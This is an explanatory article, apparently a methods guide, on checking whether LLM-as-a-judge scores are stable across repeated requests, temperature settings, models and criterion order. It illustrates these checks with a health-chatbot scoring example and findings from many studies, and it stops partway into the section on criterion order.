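# Testing whether an LLM judge's scores are stable: agreement between models, prompt changes and temperature

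## What the scores are meant to measure and what the checks test

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) together with the prompt and settings under which it scores texts. Researchers use LLM judges for grading they once paid people to do, such as comparing chatbots or marking essays. Each text that a judge scores is an item. The written scoring instructions are the rubric, and each quality that the rubric asks the judge to score is a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and tested it on 80 multi-turn questions and on votes from a public website. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

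Human scores are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers who use an LLM judge have few to compare its scores with. They can always have the same items scored again with something changed, such as the prompt, and see whether the scores change. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that most research on judges has examined whether they are consistent, and much less has examined whether they measure the right thing.

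### Scoring one answer at a time

The running example is a judge that scores a chatbot's answers to health questions from 1 to 10 on five criteria: accuracy, completeness, clarity, tone and safety. Someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot replies, warmly and in plain words, that this is fine, but doesn't mention that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it. A program puts the question, the reply and the rubric into one prompt and sends it to the judge model. The model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a range of candidates with different probabilities. The program then extracts the five scores from the text. If the judge works, it gives this reply high scores for clarity and tone and low scores for accuracy, completeness and safety.

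Published judges look much like this. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one built on GPT-4o that scored medical answers on six qualities, including medical accuracy, completeness and coherence. Its mean error fell from 1.20 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 3 as its developers added examples and then scoring guidelines to the prompt. The model stayed the same, which is a good reason to count the prompt as part of the judge.

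Some judges return a single number instead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge is told to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then return one integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. This takes less compute, but when the number changes, nobody can tell which quality caused the change. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) avoids randomly sampling a score. It takes the probability the model gave to each score from 1 to 7 and uses the weighted average.

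All of these are pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one item at a time. In pairwise scoring, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. For example, 100 answers to one question need 100 pointwise requests but 4,950 pairwise comparisons. They also note that pointwise scores may miss fine differences and probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the researcher switches to another model.

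The two formats can also lead to different conclusions about the same answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times in each format. On a ten-point scale, the mean scores of the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models still named winners in the pairwise format. Yagubyan interprets this as a forced choice inflating preferences too weak to show up on the scale. But the data also fit the explanation that the answers really differed and the scale had little room to show it, since both sets of answers averaged above 9. How often a pairwise judge reverses its verdict seems to be a poor guide to how far a score from 1 to 10 will drift, and rubric scores like the health judge's are scale scores, not pairwise verdicts.

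### Construct, reliability and construct validity

When an LLM judge gives a text 8 for completeness, the researcher has to infer from that score how complete the text is. Psychologists faced this problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what evidence a test needs before publication. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". With an LLM judge, the construct is the attribute of a text, rather than of a person, that the researcher wants the score to measure.

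Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. Once someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it might measure academic ambition. The tester then needs evidence to distinguish between them, such as a high correlation with an established anxiety scale and a negligible one with career aims. The health judge's scores need the same kind of evidence once a researcher writes that chatbot A gives more complete answers, rather than that the model gave it higher numbers.

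Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The psychologist Samuel Messick applied the idea to any systematic way of scoring, including scores for objects and products. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) also argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test itself. So whether the health judge is valid depends on how its scores are interpreted. Its tone scores might be decent evidence that a reply is polite but poor evidence that a worried patient would find it reassuring.

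A score's meaning depends first on the rubric, and rubrics for the same construct vary considerably. Chehbouni and colleagues compared prompts that different researchers had used to have judges rate the fluency of summaries in SummEval, a widely used benchmark. One prompt described fluency as grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, on a scale of 1 to 3. Another used the benchmark's own definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a word for a disorder of speech. A third asked for a score from 1 to 10 and did not define fluency. Each prompt could produce stable scores, but a reader would have no reason to treat them as the same measurement.

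Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary into machine learning for a different purpose, which was to trace unfair outcomes to gaps between a construct and what a system actually computes. They treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. For reliability, they ask whether similar inputs, possibly at different times, yield similar outputs. In one of their examples, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year, so something else probably caused the difference.

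In a footnote, Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters because it matters less for quantitative methods. That was reasonable for the systems they had in mind, but agreement matters again with LLM judges, since a researcher can give the same items to five models almost as easily as to one. Messick had also already counted the choice of scorer among the traditional sources of measurement error. It is therefore more useful here to define reliability in the broader sense, as how far scores stay the same when something that should not matter changes.

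A simple sum relates the two ideas. Jacobs and Wallach write a ruler's reading as the true height plus an error, and point out that the average of many readings settles on the true height only if the ruler is unbiased. For a judge it helps to split the error in two:

score = true quality + systematic error + random error

Random error differs from one request to the next, so it averages out over many requests, but systematic error remains. If a reply deserves a 6 and the judge reliably adds two points because the reply is long, twenty requests will still average about 8. Chehbouni and colleagues, following the social-science literature, treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each judge's scores changed little when repeated but were off in a direction particular to that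 judge.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on what a check varies. If the rubric always lists accuracy first, and coming first adds half a point, that half point is the same in every identical request, so it counts as systematic error and repetition won't expose it. Shuffling the criteria turns it into visible variation. A researcher therefore needs several checks, each of which varies something that the others hold constant.

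### Variance that has nothing to do with the construct

For Cronbach and Meehl, the central question of validation is which constructs account for the differences between scores. Some of those constructs will be unwanted. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning about data in which scores also depended heavily on a tendency to tick "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question said. A cautious student and a bold one with equal reasoning skill would get different scores, and the difference would probably persist if they took the test again.

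Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance, or "excess reliable variance", meaning that the irrelevant part of a score can be as stable as the part that measures the construct. Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate its minimum size. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. A researcher who holds that tone is independent of length can make the same calculation with the health judge's tone scores and word counts.

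LLM judges' scores do contain variance of this kind. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the one the judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge assess the pair again. Averaged over four open-weight models, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under pointwise scoring. The 9% somewhat understates the effect on pointwise scores, because it counts only reversals, and a score can rise without overtaking the other one. A second experiment measured the effect more directly, using pairs that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. Depending on the model, the pointwise scores for following the instructions were identical in 85% to 93% of those pairs. In the other 7% to 15%, they differed for reasons outside the rubric. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages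 may not carry over to current ones.

A score that changes with something irrelevant is suspect. If the health judge gives chatbot A an average of 8.1 for accuracy and chatbot B 7.6, and rewording a reply to sound more confident raises its score by half a point, then A may have scored higher only because its replies sound more confident. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about tests of people, saying that when a passing influence can change the scores, there are limits on how far the result can be read as a fact about the person.

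Messick warns that people will dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of broader mathematical ability. Likewise, a sympathetic opening line should not change the health judge's accuracy score, but it may properly raise the score for tone. The researcher has to decide what is irrelevant for each criterion, preferably before looking at any results.

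Cronbach and Meehl note that whether a psychological measure should be stable depends on the theory of the construct, since a measure of passing moods ought to change from day to day. By contrast, the text of the chatbot's reply stays the same, and so does its accuracy unless medical guidance changes, so a researcher can expect the score to stay the same too.

Construct validity thus requires stable scores, but stability is not enough. A judge that gave every reply a 7, whether good or bad, would be perfectly stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of a thermometer welded to one reading.

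### What each check changes

The usual checks differ in what the researcher changes between one round of scoring and the next.

- Nothing at all. The researcher sends exactly the same request again, and any movement in the scores is repeat noise.
- The temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of its next token more or less random. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, who work on scoring at the testing organisation ETS, include it among the settings that users need to explore before they rely on a model's scores.
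- The order of the criteria. The health judge scores safety last in one request and first in another. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) does this systematically, rotating the list so that each criterion takes each position equally often.
- The text around the item. The researcher adds a sentence with no bearing on the reply's quality, such as a remark about the weather. This change and the reordering of criteria are both perturbations: deliberate changes to the prompt that should leave the correct score where it was.
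- The model. A different LLM gets the same prompt and the same items.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that putting a prompt's rubric items in a new order effectively creates a new measuring instrument, which needs separate testing. It tests reliability using only typing errors, line breaks and swapped synonyms. This position is coherent, but a researcher who adopts it can claim only that the health judge measures accuracy when accuracy comes first on the list. Hardly anyone words their conclusions that narrowly.

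Disagreement between models raises a different problem. If one model gives the ibuprofen reply a 3 for safety and another gives it a 7, at least one score is wrong, but the gap alone doesn't show which. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, argue from experience with search engines that there are no grounds for preferring either evaluation without evidence about the validity of each. Agreement can be just as hard to interpret. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, models from three families graded replies to patients on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, and all favoured the replies of a bot built on GPT-4 over those drafted by clinicians. A preference for its own style might explain GPT-4's grades but doesn't obviously explain those of Gemini and Llama, so either the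 bot's replies were better or the models share some preference that the clinicians lack.

Researchers usually summarise this kind of agreement with an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. The ICC is near 1 when almost all the variance comes from these differences and near 0 when almost none does.

The rest of the variance comes from whatever the researcher let vary, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing what that was. Yagubyan treats each repeat of the same request as a separate rater, and the ICC therefore reflects how much scores vary between repeats. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) calculates an ICC for every pair among eight LLM set-ups and two human raters. It takes a high value between an LLM and a person to suggest that the two score alike,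 but treats a high value between two LLMs as evidence only about those two. The ICC also depends on the formula, since some versions count it as error when one judge is consistently harsher than another and some ignore it.

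## Repeating the same request and varying the temperature

Suppose the health judge gives the ibuprofen reply a 4 for accuracy, then a 5 after a researcher moves accuracy from the top of the rubric to the bottom. The new order may have caused the change, but the judge might also have returned a 5 if the researcher had sent the first request again. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher has to know how much scores vary when the request stays the same. It makes sense to measure this repeat noise first and compare the effects found in every later check with it.

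### Measuring repeat noise

The researcher picks perhaps 50 items that span the study's range of quality, sends each one five to ten times with the same prompt, model version and settings, and keeps every score. Each request has to start a new conversation, and the program that sends it mustn't return a stored copy of an earlier reply. Repeating part of the batch on another day shows whether anything has changed at the provider's end.

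For a single item, repeat noise is the standard deviation (SD) of its scores. If five requests give the ibuprofen reply 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 for accuracy, the mean is 4.2 and the SD is 0.45. To summarise a whole criterion, the researcher averages the variances (the squared SDs) of all the items and takes the square root:

repeat noise = √(average of the items' variances)

Averaging k repeats divides the noise by √k. If the noise has an SD of 0.6 points, a single score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points, and the mean of nine repeats has one of about ±0.4. The difference between two single scores has an SD of about 0.85, so a one-point gap between two replies scored once each is weak evidence that one is better. The average over 200 replies has repeat noise of only about 0.04, so a researcher can compare two chatbots on hundreds of questions even when the noise makes the score of any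 one reply nearly useless.

An average can stay stable across runs even when individual verdicts change. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders, and recorded how often swapping the order failed to reverse the verdict. For two Qwen models, the overall rate had a standard deviation below 0.003 across ten complete runs and hardly changed with temperature. But the rate covers 9,750 pairs, so hundreds of verdicts could change from run to run without changing it much, as long as the changes cancelled out.

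Five repeats of 50 items are enough to estimate the noise for a whole criterion to within roughly 5 to 10%, but they are less good for finding individual items that get different scores on different requests. If a judge gives a reply a 4 in 45% of requests and a 9 in the other 55%, three repeats will all give the same score about a quarter of the time, and the reply's score will look stable. This happens about 7% of the time with five repeats and about 0.3% with ten, so it's worth sending at least some items ten times or more.

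An SD makes no sense for judges that return labels, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent", instead of numbers. The percentage of matching repeats is easy to understand, but it overstates the judge's consistency when one label dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that two raters who both use one label 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance. They instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeats always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Their judges decided in three identical runs whether summaries were faithful to the original article. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3, and extra runs made little difference to the estimates.

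Haldar and Hockenmaier also had these models score summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Across repeated requests, the DeepSeek and Qwen models' scores were fairly stable for coherence and factual consistency but unstable for fluency. Repeat noise thus depends on the criterion as much as on the model, and a researcher who reports only one stability figure for the health judge could miss its erratic safety scores.

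### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 and assume that this removes repeat noise. At that setting the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same request should produce the same text. However, providers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

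Discrepancies this small usually change nothing. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a discrepancy can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues from different text. This has many chances to happen when a judge writes a paragraph of reasoning before its score. The customer can't see the cause, because the batch size depends on what other people are sending at that moment.

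*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough audit of how repeating a request and varying the temperature affect a judge. Zhu and Zhang had planned to study whether a model can tell from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be right. Before collecting data, they specified how stable the judge had to be. It failed to meet that requirement in two successive campaigns, so they never reached their original question.

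In the first campaign, Zhu and Zhang showed the judge an arithmetic problem and part of a candidate solution, and recorded the probability it gave to the solution being correct. They used 80 problems with four candidates each, at temperature 0. When they repeated a tenth of the problems in the same session, the probabilities typically moved by 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03. But the median rank correlation between the original and repeated orderings of the four candidates was 0.40, below the required 0.90 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

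These two results are compatible because most of the candidates were nearly tied. The gap between the two closest candidates was typically about 0.0000000003, so a tiny change in the probabilities could reorder them. In roughly 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, which left little to rank. Zhu and Zhang say that their task design caused this and that a judge with clearly different candidates may not do as badly. The 0.40 is therefore a poor estimate of how unstable judges are in general, but it is better evidence that a rank correlation means little until the researcher knows how far apart the items are.

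Sending more requests would not have made the ranking reliable enough. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version that drew up to 500 samples for each measurement, about 748,000 requests in all, and it met the 0.90 requirement in none of 500 attempts. Averaging more samples reduces the noise but can't separate items that the judge rates the same.

For the second campaign, they switched to a judge that ranked ten candidate solutions, and resent 100 byte-identical requests at least a day later. The complete ranking was unchanged for 78 of them, short of the 99 they had required. Most of the changes were small, and half of the 22 altered rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbours. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. Someone who picked the measure after seeing the results could have called the same replies unusable or almost perfectly stable.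 The sensible choice is the measure that matches how the study will use the scores. For the health judge, that's probably the change in points, since nobody needs the exact order of 200 replies.

Waiting overnight made no measurable difference to agreement, although Zhu and Zhang at first blamed it for the changes. They sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 0.805 between batches from the same day and 0.800 between batches from different days. A second round over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810, although one day was less stable than the others for no apparent reason. A researcher can therefore learn most of what there is to know about repeat noise in one afternoon. The batch on another day is still worth sending, because providers sometimes point an undated model name at a new version.

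Models from several companies had this problem. Median same-day agreement ranged from 0.74 for Mistral to 0.88 for DeepSeek, with OpenAI and Qwen in between. Nothing in the metadata returned with the replies predicted which ones would change. For example, DeepSeek's replies all carried the same identifier for the system that produced them, but their rankings still differed.

Running the model on one's own hardware makes its results more stable, but not perfectly so. Zhu and Zhang tested an open-weight judge using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Between runs, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched when there was no other traffic, but this fell to 89.3% when eight other streams of requests were running at the same time. Heavy traffic alone can therefore produce as much instability as is seen on shared services, although the experiment can't show that traffic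 is the cause there.

### What temperature does to a score

Before it produces a token, a model calculates a number for each candidate, called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities, and the temperature T enters at this step:

probability of token i = exp(logit i / T) / sum of exp(logit j / T) over all tokens j

A low temperature increases the differences between the logits and a high one reduces them. Raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities at temperature T, so the logits aren't needed if the probabilities at temperature 1 are known.

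Suppose the health judge writes a score straight away, and at temperature 1 it gives some reply a 7 with probability 0.1, an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so these probabilities become 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09. They add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 gives the probabilities in the middle row.

| Temperature | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Mean | SD |
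|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 8.17 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 0 |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of exactly 0, so by convention the model takes the most probable token. For this reply, that removes the spread in scores and moves the mean by only a fifth of a point.

The divided judge described earlier has a 45% chance of giving a reply a 4 and a 55% chance of giving it a 9. At temperature 1, its scores have a mean of 6.75 and an SD of about 2.5, a spread that should alert anyone who looks at the repeats. At temperature 0, it gives a 9 every time. A very similar reply with the percentages reversed would get a 4 every time. The researcher would see two perfectly repeatable scores five points apart, with no sign that the judge barely distinguished between the replies.

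Repeatable scores can therefore hide a judge's uncertainty. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this problem "fixed randomness". Fixing the seed, the number that starts a model's random draws, has the same problem because it only repeats one draw out of many. To show how much can depend on the draw, they had three models pick the best of five answers to a set of questions, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.25. Agreement between the three models was between 0.40 and 0.47 in the middle half of the runs but ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 overall, so a researcher with only one run could have reported agreement anywhere in that range.

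When the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, temperature also affects every token of that reasoning. In some runs the judge may mention that the ibuprofen reply leaves out the effect on blood pressure and then almost certainly give a 3 for safety, while in others it doesn't mention the omission and almost certainly gives an 8. The final score's probabilities would strongly favor one number in each run, because the uncertainty is in which reasoning the judge writes first. The calculation in the table therefore works only for judges that give the score immediately. For other judges, the researcher has to send the complete request repeatedly and look at the scores that come back.

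Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether turning off random sampling makes a judge more accurate, by comparing judges' labels for summaries with human labels. With sampling off, accuracy was 58.4% for Llama, 69.3% for DeepSeek and 79.2% for Qwen. A single run with sampling averaged 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4%, and a majority vote over three runs reached 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a single run, which is no more than the typical variation between runs, so their conclusion that it hurts performance seems too strong. The gain from voting is larger and appears in all three models. Temperature 0 is a reasonable choice for someone who can afford only one request per item, but several requests at a higher temperature seem to be a better use of money.

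### Running a temperature sweep

In a temperature sweep, the judge scores the same items at several temperatures. Reasonable choices are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, plus the setting the study uses. Fifty items with ten repeats at each of four temperatures require 2,000 requests, each returning all five of the health judge's scores. Sending the requests in random order is better than running one temperature at a time, because a busy hour on the provider's servers could otherwise look like a temperature effect.

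Three results need separate reporting, because temperature can change any of them without changing the others:

- Spread. This is the repeat noise at each temperature, worked out for each criterion as described above.
- Mean shift. For each item, the researcher subtracts its mean score at the study's usual temperature from its mean at another temperature, and then averages these differences over the items.
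- Rank order. A rank correlation shows whether the items that score highest at one temperature also do so at another.

The researcher should compare the rank correlation between two temperatures with the correlation between two batches at the same temperature. A correlation of 0.90 between scores at 0.3 and at 1.0 doesn't show that the temperature change reordered items if two batches at 0.3 correlate no better. If the study will use single scores, the researcher should also calculate the correlation from single scores, because means of ten repeats look steadier.

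### How much temperature has mattered in practice

Repeated scores usually vary more at higher temperatures, but how much more differs greatly between models. The clearest comparison is in *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective* (Chen, Chersoni and colleagues, 2026). Three models rated 2,675 Chinese compound words from 0 to 5 on how much each part contributes to the meaning and on how easily a reader could work out the whole from its parts. Each model gave its ratings without explanations, twice at a temperature of 0.2 and twice at 1.0. At 0.2, agreement between the two runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.69 and 0.85 for every model and question. At 1.0, it fell to between 0.32 and 0.49 for GPT-4 and between 0.16 and 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen-plus stayed between 0.70 and 0.79.

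A likely reason follows from the formula. If a model already puts nearly all its probability on one score, raising the temperature changes its scores little, and Qwen-plus may concentrate its probability more. Whatever the cause, a temperature of 1.0 doesn't produce the same amount of noise in every model, so a temperature sweep on one judge is weak evidence about another.

Scores can vary more between repeats without disturbing the order of the items. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge score how sycophantic (flattering and eager to agree) chatbot answers were, on a scale from −10 to 10, in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. The judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of each answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the judge's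 mean scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

But this was an easy test of rank order, because the researchers had deliberately set the three levels of answers (hostile, neutral and fawning) far apart. In a larger set of such answers, the judge's mean scores for these levels were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. Noise of one point can't move an answer from the first level to the second, and averaging over five runs had already removed much of the noise. With ten answers at each level, even a judge that separated the levels perfectly would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.94 if it gave every answer a different score. So 0.88 is near the ceiling, and it doesn't show that the judge could keep two moderately flattering answers in the same order. At a temperature of 0.5, the median SD was zero, so at least half of the answers got the same score all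 five times and a minority produced all the noise.

Temperature can also shift the mean score. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, two OpenAI models scored 21 medical students' conversations with fictional patients on eight questions, using a scale from 1 to 5. With the standard prompt, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 increased GPT-4o-mini's average score from 3.52 to 3.78 but made practically no difference to the larger GPT-4o's. The two human raters averaged 3.19, so the higher temperature moved the smaller model's average further from theirs.

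A higher temperature can raise the average score because it gives more weight to the less probable scores. The average rises if most of those lie above the most probable one. Most of the eight set-ups in that study had an ICC of 0.76 to 0.87 between two rounds of scoring the same students, but an ICC for two rounds at one temperature can't reveal that another temperature would have raised everyone's score. A researcher who used the small model to score chatbot A at a temperature of 0.2 and chatbot B at 0.7 could mistake the difference in settings for a difference in quality.

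The smallest temperature effect was reported in a study of physics exams, *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had GPT-4o score ten handwritten answers at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, four times each, and calculated an ICC for four instructors and GPT-4o together. When the prompt contained only the rubric and instructions, the ICC was 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four temperatures, and they conclude that temperature has a limited effect.

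That ICC describes the average of five raters, four of whom were people, so changing the temperature could hardly have moved it much. The scores for individual students are less reassuring. One student's answer got 20 points every time at every temperature. Another, which the instructors gave 14.5 on average, got a mean of 13.0 from GPT-4o at temperature 0.3 and 9.25 at 0.5. The four repeats at each setting had an SD of about 4 points, so the 3.75-point gap between those means is little more than repeat noise would produce by itself. The main problem for this answer was that its scores varied so much between repeats even at a single low temperature, and changing the temperature didn't cause or fix that.

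Tang and colleagues also found that agreement was worst on middling answers, for both the people and GPT-4o. A sweep that uses only excellent and terrible answers will probably make any judge look stable, so the sample should include plenty of middling ones.

### What fifty repeats showed, and what temperature 0 left unsolved

Yagubyan, whose comparison of pairwise and pointwise judging came up earlier, repeated requests far more than most researchers do. The main experiment used 8,700 requests, all at a temperature of 1. The two judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and the 29 tasks ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and role play. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, as a stress test.

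The pairwise results are expressed as a flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of repeats)

The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so roughly one verdict in seven differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same task. The rate varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight of the 29 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Both had flip rates above 20% on eight tasks, and the highest was 56%. A rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie, which makes three possible verdicts. Most of the instability was in coding, writing and reasoning tasks, and little was in knowledge questions.

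For a rubric judge, the scores from 1 to 10 matter more. Their repeat noise was about 0.60 points, which gives the ±1.2 margin mentioned earlier for a single score. About 45% of the variance came from repeats of the same request and 55% from differences between tasks. The ICC between repeats was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Noise made up a large share of the variance because nearly all the answers were good, so the differences between them were small. With a wider range of quality, the same 0.60 points would have been a smaller share, so the figure in points is probably more useful to carry over to another study.

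Yagubyan then repeated the pairwise comparisons at temperature 0, ten times per task. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 tasks, and on one of those its verdicts split evenly. Yagubyan attributes this to the kind of server-side variation described above and concludes that temperature 0 is necessary but not sufficient for consistent judging.

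Two details of the design complicate this comparison. In the main experiment, the program randomised which answer came first, so the requests weren't strictly identical. If it did the same at temperature 0, a judge that always preferred the first answer would split about evenly over ten repeats without any randomness in its calculations, so some of the remaining flips could be order effects. The expected flip rate is also lower with ten repeats than with 50, because small samples are more likely to be lopsided. For a judge that picks either answer with equal probability, it is about 38% over ten repeats and 44% over 50. The true fall may therefore have been slightly smaller than the measured one. Sending each pair in one fixed order, the same number of times at both temperatures, would have avoided both problems.

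A larger gap for anyone who uses a rubric is that Yagubyan ran no pointwise scoring at temperature 0, so we can't tell from these data how much of the 0.60 points would have disappeared.

Yagubyan also estimated how many repeats are enough by drawing smaller samples from the 50 and checking how often their majority verdict matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three repeats to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 repeats to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These numbers apply to choosing a winner between two good answers. For scores, the square-root rule is simpler. With noise of 0.60 points, a researcher who wants a standard error of 0.2 for each reply's mean score needs (0.60 / 0.2)² = 9 repeats.

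Repeating every item that many times would be wasteful. The researcher can instead send each item three to five times, see which items' scores vary, and use the remaining requests on those. The researcher then has to keep every score, because stopping as soon as the judge gives the same answer twice would make it look more stable than it is.

### Models without a temperature setting

A temperature sweep isn't possible with many reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 when it released its first such model, o1, in 2024. According to DeepSeek's guide to its R1 model, setting the temperature would cause no error but have no effect. More recently, Zhu and Zhang found a provider that rejected a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6.

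A temperature setting that the service ignores is more dangerous than one it rejects, because no error message appears. Every run in the sweep then uses the same temperature, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference and report this as evidence of a stable judge.

A researcher can start with the provider's current documentation for the exact model version, but it isn't always right. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which services didn't handle settings as documented. Some services rejected settings they should have ignored, and one ignored a limit on reply length and exceeded it 39-fold. The researcher can test the temperature setting directly in a few minutes by asking for something open-ended, such as a two-sentence story about a harbour, ten times at the lowest temperature and ten times at the highest. If the setting works, the first ten stories should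 be nearly identical and the others should vary. If both sets vary equally, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

If the judge's temperature can't be changed, the best substitute for varying it is to repeat each item more times, perhaps 20, at the one available setting. This can't show how the scores would behave at another temperature, but nobody could use the judge at another temperature anyway. The repeats measure the noise that will affect the study, and they reveal items on which the judge's scores are split, which temperature 0 would have hidden.

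Many reasoning models do let the user choose how much reasoning to do, often as low, medium or high effort. Varying the effort is also worthwhile, with spread, mean shift and rank order again reported separately. Unlike temperature, which changes how the model draws from its probabilities, more effort gives the model more text to work from and may improve the scores. If the health judge's safety scores fall at high effort, longer reasoning may be picking up omissions like the one in the ibuprofen reply more often. To find out, the researcher would need to read some of the explanations or compare the scores with a doctor's.

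Researchers can run a true temperature sweep on an open-weight model, where they control the temperature themselves. The result would apply only to that model, given how differently GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus reacted to the same change. If a judge returns only a number and the provider reveals the probability of each possible score, researchers can use the formula above to calculate the effect of any temperature without sending another request.

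## Randomising the order of the criteria

Once a researcher has measured repeat noise, it's easy to test whether the order of the criteria also changes the scores. This is worth doing for any judge that scores several criteria in one request, because the order is usually arbitrary.

### How one score can affect the next

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. When the health judge scores safety last, it has already written its scores for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. If those four scores are high, a high safety score may become more probable, even if the reply leaves out something important for safety. This resembles what psychologists call anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen.

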